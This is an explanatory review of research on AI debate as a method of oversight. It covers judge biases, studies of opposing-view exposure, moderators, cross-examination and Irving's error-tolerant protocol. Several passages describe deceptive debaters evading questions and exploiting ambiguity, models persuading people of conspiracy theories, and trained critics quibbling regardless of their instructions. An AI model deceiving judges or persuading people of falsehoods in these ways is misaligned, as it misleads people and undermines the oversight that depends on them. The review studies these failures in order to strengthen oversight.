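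This scoring rule rewards judges for reporting how sure they really are. Ignoring the penalty for extra rounds, a judge who is 70% sure can expect a score of −0.88 by reporting 70%, and −1.10 by reporting 90%. The penalty discourages judges from prolonging a debate that has stopped being useful.

Every judge received this feedback, so we can't tell from the experiment how much it helped. Judges were still overconfident, since those who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time. In 38% of the debates they got wrong, judges had missed a clear argument from the honest debater. In 33%, they had stopped after one round or immediately after changing their minds, before anyone could answer their latest reasoning. Practice might reduce both kinds of mistake, although a rule requiring one more round would be a simpler fix for stopping early.

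Extra guidance can also fail. Recchia and colleagues gave half of their 106 participants a list of research questions that an AI model had written to help them check its answer. These participants did no better overall than the others, and their estimates improved slightly less. When the model's answer was wrong, experts judged only 39% of its suggested questions likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer. Some participants seem to have worked through the list, found nothing that contradicted the model, and become more confident in its wrong answer.

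Training people to overcome a mistaken belief is probably harder than training them to pay attention. Michael and colleagues recommend training judges on difficult questions where they hold strong but inaccurate beliefs. The training would also need to include debates in which the judge's first answer is right, or judges might learn to distrust their first answers. Researchers could then test trained and untrained judges on a new subject, counting the wrong answers they correct and the right answers they abandon.

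## Does hearing the other side correct a judge or harden the view?

Every debate exposes the judge to an opposing case. Researchers call this cross-cutting exposure, a term that covers encountering either opposing arguments or people who hold opposing views. On questions of fact, it usually moves people toward the evidence they hear and seldom hardens a false belief. The greater danger for AI debate is that a persuasive false case can also move judges, including those who began with the right answer.

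Developers could expose judges to the other side by having them hear opposing arguments in the debate, read about the subject beforehand, or have contact with people who disagree with them. Only the first has reasonable evidence of making judges more accurate. Reading beforehand can make people surer of a wrong answer, and research on contact with opponents mostly measures attitudes rather than accuracy.

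### Following political opponents on Twitter

The best-known evidence that contact with opponents hardens views comes from Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*. They surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week, then offered a randomly chosen group $11 to follow an automated account for a month. Participants agreed without knowing that the account would repost 24 messages a day from politicians, media outlets and other prominent voices on the other side. Before and after the month, participants gave their opinions on ten policy statements, which the researchers used to place them on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative.

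Republicans who received the offer ended up 0.12 points more conservative than those who did not (p = 0.008). Democrats became 0.02 points more liberal, a change indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.45).

Bail and colleagues estimate a much larger effect, 0.60 points, for Republicans who could answer every weekly question about the messages. Most of the increase comes from averaging the effect over fewer people. Only 53 of the 316 Republicans who received the offer met this standard. If the offer affected nobody else, an average of 0.12 points across all 316 works out at about 0.7 points for each of the 53. The larger estimate therefore adds little evidence that closer attention hardened views more.

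Bail and colleagues could not identify what caused the shift. Participants may have reacted to seeing more politics of any kind, or to the prominent people whose messages they saw. The policy questions also had no right answers, so the experiment cannot show whether anyone became less accurate. The little evidence on accuracy comes from judging panels, where discussion improved the accuracy of mixed groups of seven AI judges but not of groups of people.

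### Factual corrections rarely backfire

An older finding seemed more threatening to debate. In 2010, the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that conservatives who read a correction saying Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe that it had them. They called this the backfire effect. If it were common, an honest debater could lose votes by presenting good evidence.

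Tom Wood and Ethan Porter then tested corrections on many more topics. In an early version of their work, described by Poynter (2016), 8,100 people saw corrections on 36 topics, and only the one about Iraqi weapons backfired. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2017) expanded the study to more than 10,100 people and 52 issues, and concluded that none of the corrections backfired. According to Mind Hacks' *the backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections significantly improved factual beliefs on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives.

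The Logic of Science's *Is the “backfire effect” real?* (2026) lists more than a dozen other studies that found no consistent backfire, and the researchers who first reported the effect helped write several of them.

These results are compatible with the Twitter experiment, since Bail and colleagues point out that they tested a month of political messages, not attempts to correct factual errors. A debate judge's task is closer to evaluating a factual correction. But nobody disputed the corrections in the correction experiments, whereas in a debate the other side does so at once. A judge can also move toward the truth but not far enough to choose it, as the earlier worked example showed.

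### Both sides in one message

*Can I Stick to My Guns?* (Brenes Peralta, Wojcieszak and Lelkes, 2021) compared balanced and one-sided messages. The participants were 677 Americans who had already taken a side on cutting carbon emissions and on admitting Syrian refugees. On each issue, they read three short messages that supported their view, opposed it, or presented both sides. They rated each message's strength and listed their thoughts about it.

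The table shows the average number of thoughts people listed.

| Type of thought | Issue | One-sided messages | Balanced messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting arguments on their own side | Climate | 7.1 | 3.1 |
| Supporting arguments on their own side | Refugees | 8.4 | 4.5 |
| Attacking arguments on the other side | Climate | 6.2 | 1.2 |
| Attacking arguments on the other side | Refugees | 6.7 | 1.4 |

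The drop in supporting thoughts may only reflect shorter arguments. The balanced messages were no longer than the others, so they had room for only about half as much of each side's case, and people wrote about half as many supporting thoughts. But attacking thoughts fell by about four fifths, more than the shorter arguments can explain.

One possible reason is that a balanced message, like a debate transcript, already contains the objections that readers would otherwise have to invent. However, a reader who writes down no objection may just have accepted the one on the page, so fewer attacks do not necessarily mean a more open mind. People also still rated messages on their own side as the strongest. On climate, those messages averaged 5.5 out of 7, compared with 4.4 for balanced messages and 3.5 for opposing ones.

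In a study by Brenes Peralta and colleagues, every group moved toward the middle on average. This supports a milder claim than their conclusion that congenial messages polarized people while balanced ones did not. On climate, people who read balanced messages moved 0.62 points on a seven-point scale, and those who read congenial messages moved 0.31. On refugees, balanced and congenial messages did not clearly differ. About a quarter of participants started at one end of a scale, where they could only stay put or become more moderate, so some of this movement would probably have happened anyway.

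The experiment is still reasonable evidence that hearing both sides does not harden views, and it fits the Norwegian finding that two-sided arguments reinforced attitudes less than one-sided ones. Brenes Peralta and colleagues also asked some participants to imagine themselves as an unbiased judge in a debate and others to imagine trying to win it. The two groups responded similarly to balanced messages. With opposing messages about climate, those imagining themselves as judges listed fewer attacks (5.0) than those trying to win (6.6).

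### Conversations about conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories are more useful than opinions about refugee policy, which cannot show whether an opposing argument makes people more accurate. Most conspiracy theories are false, and their believers often hold them firmly.

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (*Science*, 2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. Some participants then discussed the theory for three rounds with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which had instructions to persuade them that it was false. Others discussed an unrelated subject. The conversations about the theory reduced belief in it by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months.

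*Just the facts*, a 2025 follow-up by the same researchers, varied the model's instructions and found that its success depended on presenting facts and evidence. This is encouraging for debate because the honest side should have better evidence.

But a 20% reduction often leaves a person believing the theory. Someone whose belief fell from 80 out of 100 to 64 would still give the wrong verdict in a debate. The model also had no opponent. A second model could have defended the theory by disputing the evidence or supplying reasons the believer had not thought of.

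### Letting people choose whom to hear

In *Argumentative Experience*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024) built a system in which GPT-4 generated characters with different professions, who took turns arguing with one another about a controversial question. Forty university students used this system for four topics, such as universal basic income and animal testing. For another four, they used a search engine that displayed arguments for and against side by side. An eye tracker recorded what they read.

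The AI discussion did no better than the search engine. Students spent 52% of their reading time on opposing arguments with the discussion and 54% with the search engine, adjusted for how many characters took each side. On a scale combining opinion and confidence, they moved away from their original views by an average of 0.40 with the discussion and 0.47 with the search engine, and neither difference was significant.

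One reason may be that students could choose the characters. On average, they picked about one more character who agreed with them than who disagreed. In some cases they picked only one side, and Shi and colleagues had to exclude those cases from the main comparison. Students who chose more opposing characters changed their views more (a correlation of 0.38), though they may already have been more willing to change.

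Shi and colleagues also report that the discussion partly protected students who were generally more prone to confirmation bias. These students looked less at opposing content, and this pattern seemed weaker with the discussion than with the search engine. But the difference was not significant on either measure of attention (p = 0.085 and p = 0.150), so the benefit is uncertain.

An AI debate avoids the problem of choice because the judge cannot dismiss the opposing debater. But the result is a reason not to assume that a lively exchange works better than a plain list of arguments. It may not apply to judges, since most topics had no agreed answer and nobody had to give a verdict.

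### Showing people the case against a trusted model

The first of the two experiments by Recchia and colleagues measured accuracy directly. As described earlier, half of the 192 participants read an AI model's arguments for both possible answers before consulting it, which made them defer to the model less.

On average, participants initially gave the model's own answer a 53% chance of being right. Someone who started at 53% and raised their estimate by the average amount would finish at about 85% without the two arguments and 77% with them.

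Participants who saw both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, but the difference was not significant. In an unplanned comparison, Recchia and colleagues found that the arguments helped when the model was wrong, and found no matching loss when it was right. The overall benefit may have been hard to detect because the model was wrong on only one question in four. If the whole four-point gap came from those questions, the gap on them would be about 16 points.

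However, the extra arguments made people's stated confidence match the truth less well. The group that saw both arguments had a Brier score of 0.376, compared with 0.329 for the other group (lower is better; p = 0.006). Recchia and colleagues attribute this difference to the model usually being right, which meant that people who were confident in its answers scored better. If so, the result might reverse with a less reliable model.

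Each participant received one question that the model had answered wrongly, and 72 of the 192 still got it right. Recchia and colleagues read those 72 conversations to find out how. In 20 of them, the model switched to the right answer and argued for it. In 40, participants noticed contradictions, worked out the answer from several of the model's replies, or both. The other 12 involved slips, outside knowledge or no useful information. So only about a fifth of participants caught the model's mistake by questioning it, and the researchers warn that this would be harder with a model that could lie consistently.

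Recchia and colleagues also reexamined a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with an AI model had outperformed both the model alone and people working alone. On general-knowledge questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a right answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered when they knew the answer and otherwise trusted the model. Harder questions may also just have led to longer conversations. But if Recchia and colleagues are right, the earlier success is weak evidence of whether people can detect the mistakes of a model that knows more than they do.

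### Reading before the debate

A judge who knows little about the subject might benefit from reading about it first. The second experiment by Recchia and colleagues tests this, because its 106 participants stated their confidence before and after researching an AI model's answers online.

Research helped on average. In the group that received only the model's answer, it roughly doubled the odds that people assigned to the right answer. But people became more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, including in a later group that could earn $15 for every right answer. Many said they had found nothing to contradict the model, and one wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

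This reasoning is not foolish. Suppose a person starts out 75% confident in the model's answer, and their research would expose 40% of its mistakes without ever casting doubt on a right answer. If they find nothing wrong, their confidence should rise to:

0.75 ÷ (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.6) ≈ 83%

They would then reasonably be more confident in some wrong answers, but their average confidence across all the wrong answers should fall. Their confidence would drop to zero in the 40% of cases where they found the mistake and rise to 83% in the rest, for an average of 50%. Recchia and colleagues found that average confidence in the wrong answers rose instead, so people must have given too much weight to supporting evidence or to finding no contradiction.

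Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, and it probably is. Alternatively, online sources may have been misleading on the same questions that the model got wrong, since it had presumably learned from similar material. Unbiased people who had no reason to suspect their sources could then become more confident in a wrong answer. In either case, more reading would not fix the mistake.

A comparison group of ten people did the same research without seeing any AI answer. They were right 73% of the time, almost the same as the other groups, so seeing the model's answer first did not clearly lower accuracy. But their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, compared with 4 among people who saw only the model's answer. Two of the ten scored higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment, and two scored close to chance. People who trust the same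 model probably make the same mistakes, so putting several of them on a panel would help less.

The way judges search for information could add to the problem. *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024) reports that people using AI-powered conversational search asked more questions to confirm their views than people using ordinary web search. Instead of letting judges search, developers could give them all the same balanced briefing, written before anyone knows which answer the debaters will defend. This would at least prevent judges from searching only for support for their views, though any mistake in the briefing would reach all of them.

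Recchia and colleagues recommend testing whether extra time improves or worsens judgments when a judge starts out wrong. They also warn that judges may guess which answer a model prefers even if nobody tells them. For example, someone checking whether a capable model is safe may expect the model to say so, and may already be inclined to believe it. They caution that their results concern simple methods and provide little evidence about how well stronger ones, such as longer debates, would work.

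### When the judge was right to begin with

Hearing the other side can correct a judge only if the judge is wrong. If the judge is right, the other side is arguing for the false answer, and even an unbiased judge may find its case convincing. Suppose an unbiased judge is 70% confident in the true answer. The true side makes an argument with a likelihood ratio of 2 in favor of the true answer, and the false side makes a more impressive one with a ratio of 6 in favor of the false answer. The judge's odds on the true answer fall from 2.33 to 0.78, a probability of 44%, so the judge now picks the false answer.

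In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o discuss conspiracy theories with people who were unsure about them. The model raised belief when told to argue for a theory about as much as it lowered belief when told to argue against one. A later conversation could reverse the increase in belief, which is some reason to expect that an honest opponent would help.

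Whether a debate improves accuracy overall depends on how many judges start out right. Let c be the share of mistaken judges that the debate corrects, and let m be the share of initially correct judges that it misleads. Accuracy rises only if the share who start out right is below:

c ÷ (c + m)

In the COVID-19 debates run by Rahman and colleagues, c was 45% and m was 15%, so the break-even point is 75%. In the science debates run by Carro and colleagues, the figures were 35% and 11%, for a break-even point of about 76%. Judges in both studies started well below these levels, and debate raised their accuracy. If 90% of judges had started right and the COVID-19 rates had held, debate would have lowered accuracy to 81%.

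The rates would probably change, because a question that nine judges in ten can already answer is likely to be easier, and the false case harder to defend. A fall to 81% would also do little harm in training, since the honest debater would still win most verdicts. It would matter more to someone using a debate to decide a real question, who might have got a better answer from the judges' first opinions. Even so, the COVID-19 study found that judges who start out right are safer with a debate than with a single adviser.

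Debate would improve accuracy more often if it were harder to make a false case convincing. In the 2026 conspiracy experiments, telling GPT-4o to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote the theories. But the critics that Kenton and colleagues trained learned to quibble regardless of their instructions. An instruction may therefore not be enough for a debater rewarded in training for winning, and someone would have to check its claims.

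## What can moderators and debate rules do?

A moderator can sometimes keep a like-minded group from becoming more extreme, but there is little evidence that moderation makes people more accurate. Rules for judges and debaters are meant more directly to improve accuracy. The evidence for rules about how judges should think comes mostly from psychology and the courts, and the evidence for rules about debaters comes from a few debate experiments.

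### Moderated discussion in Finland

In *Deliberation within and across Enclaves*, Grönlund, Herne and Setälä (2013) tested whether like-minded groups become more extreme when a trained moderator runs the discussion. They surveyed people in south-west Finland about immigration, scored their views from 0 (against) to 14 (in favor), and left out those near the middle. The 207 volunteers who came for the day heard a factual briefing and then spent four hours, including lunch, in groups of about eight. Some groups contained only opponents of immigration, some contained only supporters, and the rest had four of each. The moderators read out rules about giving reasons, respecting other people's opinions and staying open to them. They stepped in if someone dominated the discussion or withdrew from it.

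A control group of 369 people only filled in the surveys.

| Participants | Average view before | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents in like-minded groups | 5.05 | +0.67 |
| Opponents in mixed groups | 4.33 | +1.80 |
| Opponents in the control group | 4.21 | +0.49 |
| Supporters in like-minded groups | 10.44 | +0.29 |
| Supporters in mixed groups | 9.95 | −0.06 |
| Supporters in the control group | 10.06 | −0.51 |

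Opponents of immigration who talked only to each other became more favorable to it, the reverse of group polarization. Grönlund and colleagues conclude that the discussion rules curbed polarization. However, opponents in the control group moved almost as far without discussion. Supporters became more favorable in like-minded groups and less favorable in the control group, a difference of 0.80 points. So the moderators may have prevented polarization among opponents, but probably not among supporters. The experiment can't show whether moderators had this effect, because every discussion group had one.

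The participants also became better informed about immigration, answering 43% of ten factual questions correctly before the event and 63% afterward. Like-minded and mixed groups improved by similar amounts. But they improved on the questions that the briefing had covered, so they probably learned more from the briefing than from the discussion.

A second Finnish experiment, in 2014, did vary the moderation. In *Samtal om svenskan* (2018), Lindell, Strandberg and colleagues analyzed 187 Finnish speakers who discussed the status of Swedish in Finland for two hours. Each group contained only people who favored Swedish or only people who were critical of it. A moderator enforced discussion rules in about half of the groups and just watched in the others, which had no rules.

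On another 14-point scale, people in the groups without rules became 0.31 points more extreme on average, while people in the moderated groups became 0.16 points less extreme (p = 0.01). *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?* (2019) reports the same pattern from this experiment.

That p-value makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Lindell and colleagues used one-sided tests, which roughly halve the p-value, and treated members of the same group as independent even though they had heard the same conversation. The difference is also only about half a point out of 14. Because the rules and the active moderator were always used together, the experiment can't show which mattered.

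Like-minded discussion can have a moderating effect in other settings too. *Deliberation in group decisions* used a dictator game, in which players decide how much money to keep and how much to give away. Groups of only selfish players behaved less extremely than individuals did.

Under one rule in the Swedish-language experiment, no opinion was right or wrong and nobody had the final truth. That rule is reasonable for discussing language policy, but it would suit a panel of debate judges badly because they have to find the right answer. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, the human judges who discussed science debates also had a neutral coordinator, and their accuracy did not improve. AISI lists as an open question whether discussion among human raters improves AI training.

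### Agreement through an AI mediator

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) replaced the conversation with an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Their experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain, usually in groups of five, and covered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

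Each person first wrote an opinion privately. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predictions to hold a simulated election and showed the group the winning statements. Members privately ranked these and criticized the favorite, and the system wrote a revised version.

In one experiment, a randomly chosen member of each group also wrote a statement and earned a bonus if the group preferred it. People chose the AI's statement 56% of the time. Tessler and colleagues also measured agreement, defined as the percentage of members on the larger side minus the percentage on the smaller side. The AI mediator raised agreement by about eight points, but agreement did not change among people who only read and rated each other's opinions.

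However, a group can agree more while becoming less accurate. Suppose three of five judges favor the false answer, so that the agreement score is 60 − 40 = 20. If the other two give in, the score rises to 100 while the share of judges who are right falls from 40% to zero. This is a realistic worry because in these experiments the initial majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%. The majority grew more often even though the mediator's revised statements gave minority opinions slightly more weight than their share of the group justified.

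The mediator does not check facts, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions may lead it to write an ill-informed statement. They also trained it to produce statements that people would endorse, so if a panel shared a misconception, the mediator could easily win endorsement by repeating it.

A mediator for debate judges could instead list the points on which the judges disagree and quote what each debater said about them, without proposing a verdict. Researchers could test whether this makes judges more accurate on questions with known answers.

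Moderators can introduce biases. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* warns that a mediator may misread people from under-represented groups or those who struggle to express their views, and so write statements that favor more articulate members. Tessler and colleagues found no evidence that slanted statements explained the changes in opinion they observed, but they tested only one system, on British political questions.

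A human moderator can influence a group without stating an opinion. In the Finnish immigration groups, for example, the moderator could choose the next topic from a list the members had made when conversation stalled. On a debate panel, a moderator who chose whether to discuss the snow in New York or the latitude of Cape Cod could decide the verdict. An AI moderator built from the same model as the debaters might make the same mistakes they do. Developers could look for such problems by rotating moderators and checking whether one moderator's panels keep changing their votes in the same direction.

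### Rules for the judge

That check works only if judges record their votes before the discussion. Recording their views before the debate is also useful, as earlier sections explained, but asking for those views might affect the verdict. The COVID-19 and science experiments cannot show whether asking had an effect, because they asked every judge. Brauer and colleagues found that repeating a view can strengthen it, so it is probably best to ask once and keep the answer private.

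Developers can also show the same debate to different judges in opposite speaking orders, since speaking first was an advantage in the detective debates. Liu and colleagues report that the manipulated side in those debates won 67% of verdicts when it spoke first and 50% when it spoke second. Swapping the order would stop either debater from consistently benefiting from speaking first, but it would not make any individual judge better at telling which side is right.

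Changing how judges think is harder. In 1984, Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston ran a version of the capital punishment experiment in which they told some students to be as objective and unbiased as possible. These students still favored the study that supported their side. The researchers told others to ask themselves whether they would have rated a study the same way if it had found the opposite, and these students rated the studies much more evenly. This instruction, known as "consider the opposite," probably worked better because it gave people a specific comparison to make.

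A debate judge could ask the same question about each argument. In the earlier worked example, the judge gave unwelcome evidence half its weight and finished 51% confident in the false answer. If asking the question completely removed that bias, the judge would finish 27% confident in the false answer and choose correctly.

But the instruction can only correct a double standard. A judge who weighs both sides evenly will still choose the false answer if they start out sure enough of it. Similarly, a judge who thinks a snowier city must be farther north could ask whether they would accept the argument if Rome were the snowier city. They would honestly answer yes and keep the mistaken premise.

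Debate judges could also use checklists. Liu and colleagues describe proposals by the legal scholars Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich to have courtroom judges work through several factors in a set order instead of relying on intuition. Liu and colleagues report that such measures have made different judges' decisions more consistent. That would help with random errors, but if judges share a misconception, it could lead them to make the same mistake more consistently.

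For AI debate, Liu and colleagues suggest asking judges to assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before they decide, and call for experiments to test this. Such a checklist might help most with oversights, such as the clear honest arguments that judges missed in the debates run by Michael and colleagues. Judges could also have to write down each side's best unanswered point before voting.

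An experiment could randomly assign debate judges to use a checklist, consider the opposite of their initial view, or receive no special instructions. An instruction that makes judges doubt themselves could help those who were initially wrong but harm those who were initially right.

### Rules for the debaters

Rules for debaters can help the judge see who is wrong. The simplest is to let debaters quote a source and have software confirm that the words appear in it. Quotations helped judges in the early story experiments described in the first section.

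Checking quotations prevents fabrication but not selective quoting, and it does not show that the source is right. In the COVID-19 debates, the debater defending the wrong answer could cite real web pages that contained misinformation. A judge who already trusts such a page may find a verified quotation from it more convincing.

A dishonest debater can also avoid saying anything definite. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates held at OpenAI in 2019, in which human debaters argued about tricky physics problems. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. Free-form debates did not work reliably even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, or steered attention away from the weak part of their argument.

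Barnes and colleagues responded by focusing each new round on a single disputed claim. This revealed that a debater could exploit an ambiguous claim by reinterpreting it whenever the opponent attacked it.

One of their questions shows how this could happen. An ice cube containing a large air bubble floats in a glass of water, and the debaters must say whether the water level will fall, rise or stay the same when the ice melts. It will stay the same. Suppose the dishonest debater says it will fall because "the bubble's volume disappears." This could mean that the whole cube took up more space than the meltwater, which is true but irrelevant because part of the cube was above the surface. It could also mean that the part below the surface took up more space than the meltwater, which would make the level fall but is false. The debater can defend the true meaning when challenged and rely on the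 false one to reach the conclusion.

Cross-examination is meant to prevent this. The honest debater can question copies of the opponent as it was when it made the claim. Here the question could be whether "volume" refers to the whole cube or only to the part under water. The copies do not know what happened later in the debate and cannot communicate with each other. If they all give the same answer, the dishonest debater is committed to one meaning and the honest debater can attack it. If they give different answers, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction.

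Barnes and colleagues propose rules that limit each question and answer to 200 characters. A debater can ask roughly ten times and choose which answer to show, so the judge has little extra to read.

In theory, cross-examination also extends the range of questions that debate can settle from PSPACE, described in the first section, to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions may be far too long for anyone to read. The debaters never have to write out such a solution, because they can ask a copy about any part of it. The copy can act like a document that was finished before the questioning began, because it cannot change one part to suit an objection to another.

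Unlike AI systems, people cannot be copied in this way, so for human experiments Barnes and colleagues suggest putting two people on each team or relying on debaters to answer as they would have earlier. They report that cross-examination seemed to help in practice but give no figures. AISI notes that later experiments with human debaters, such as those by Michael and colleagues, did not use cross-examination, and it would like researchers to try to replicate the benefit.

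Even with this method, a dishonest debater can build an argument so large that the honest debater knows it must contain a mistake but cannot find it. It is also unclear whether forcing a debater to state a false claim helps if the judge believes the claim.

### A protocol that tolerates some human errors

In May 2025, Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of AI debate, proposed a protocol for cases where people are sometimes wrong and nobody knows on which questions. One debater, the claimant, tries to establish a statement, and a critic tries to refute it. Their argument eventually narrows to simpler questions, which a person answers.

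The protocol assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε (epsilon) of some reference collection of questions. With ε = 2%, it would work as follows:

1. The developers make a frozen copy of the critic at the start of the debate. This copy decides which questions the critic will reject.
2. They show the copy a random sample of the reference questions to check that it rejects no more than about 2% of them, or around 20 in 1,000. They reset it after each question so that it cannot adapt its answers.
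3. The debate begins. Whenever it reaches a question for a person, the developers ask the copy whether to reject that question.
4. If the copy rejects it, the critic can replace the person's answer with any answer it likes. Otherwise the person's answer stands.

The frozen copy is needed because a full list of rejected questions could be impossibly long. Cross-examination uses the same technique, though Irving points out that the copy might have to work out a lot in advance.

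If a false claim depends on human mistakes, the critic can replace the wrong answers with right ones. The critic can also replace correct answers with false ones, so a true claim survives only if the argument for it does not depend on any small set of answers the critic may overwrite. In theory, with debaters of unlimited ability, the claimant can win exactly when such an argument exists. Irving supports the protocol with a theoretical argument rather than an experiment, and it is less clear what happens with real debaters, who may not be able to find every relevant set of errors.

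Its main weakness is the choice of reference questions. Suppose people are wrong on 2% of the questions they ordinarily face, but the debaters steer half of the final questions into that 2%. Then half of the answers that decide the debates are wrong.

If the developers measure the critic's limit on ordinary questions, the critic can overwrite all of those wrong answers. But it can then also overwrite half of the answers that decide the debates, which could make many true claims impossible to establish. If they measure the limit on the final questions instead, the critic can overwrite only 2 answers in every 100, while 50 are wrong, so the assumption that people are wrong at most 2% of the time is false. Developers can at least observe which final questions trained debaters produce, whereas they may not know what a representative set of ordinary questions looks like.

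The computer scientist Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε, since many of the questions people would have to answer have no known answers. Irving replied that developers can sometimes get more accurate answers by using more resources, such as a team of experts with extra time. If the experts disagreed with ordinary judges on 10 of 500 sampled questions, and were right each time, that would suggest an error rate of about 2%. But this method would miss any mistakes the experts shared with the judges.

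Another objection in the same discussion was that even a small ε might give the critic too much power. For instance, questions relevant to the latitude of Rome make up far less than 2% of the questions people ordinarily answer, so the critic could reject all of them, and the claimant could never establish that Rome is further north than New York.

Irving's other suggestion was for developers to raise ε until debate stopped making progress on the task they cared about, then lower it a little. He admitted this was not ideal. If debate remained useful only up to ε = 1% but people were wrong on 5% of the reference questions, the critic could not correct all of their mistakes, and a false claim that relied on an uncorrected mistake could still win.
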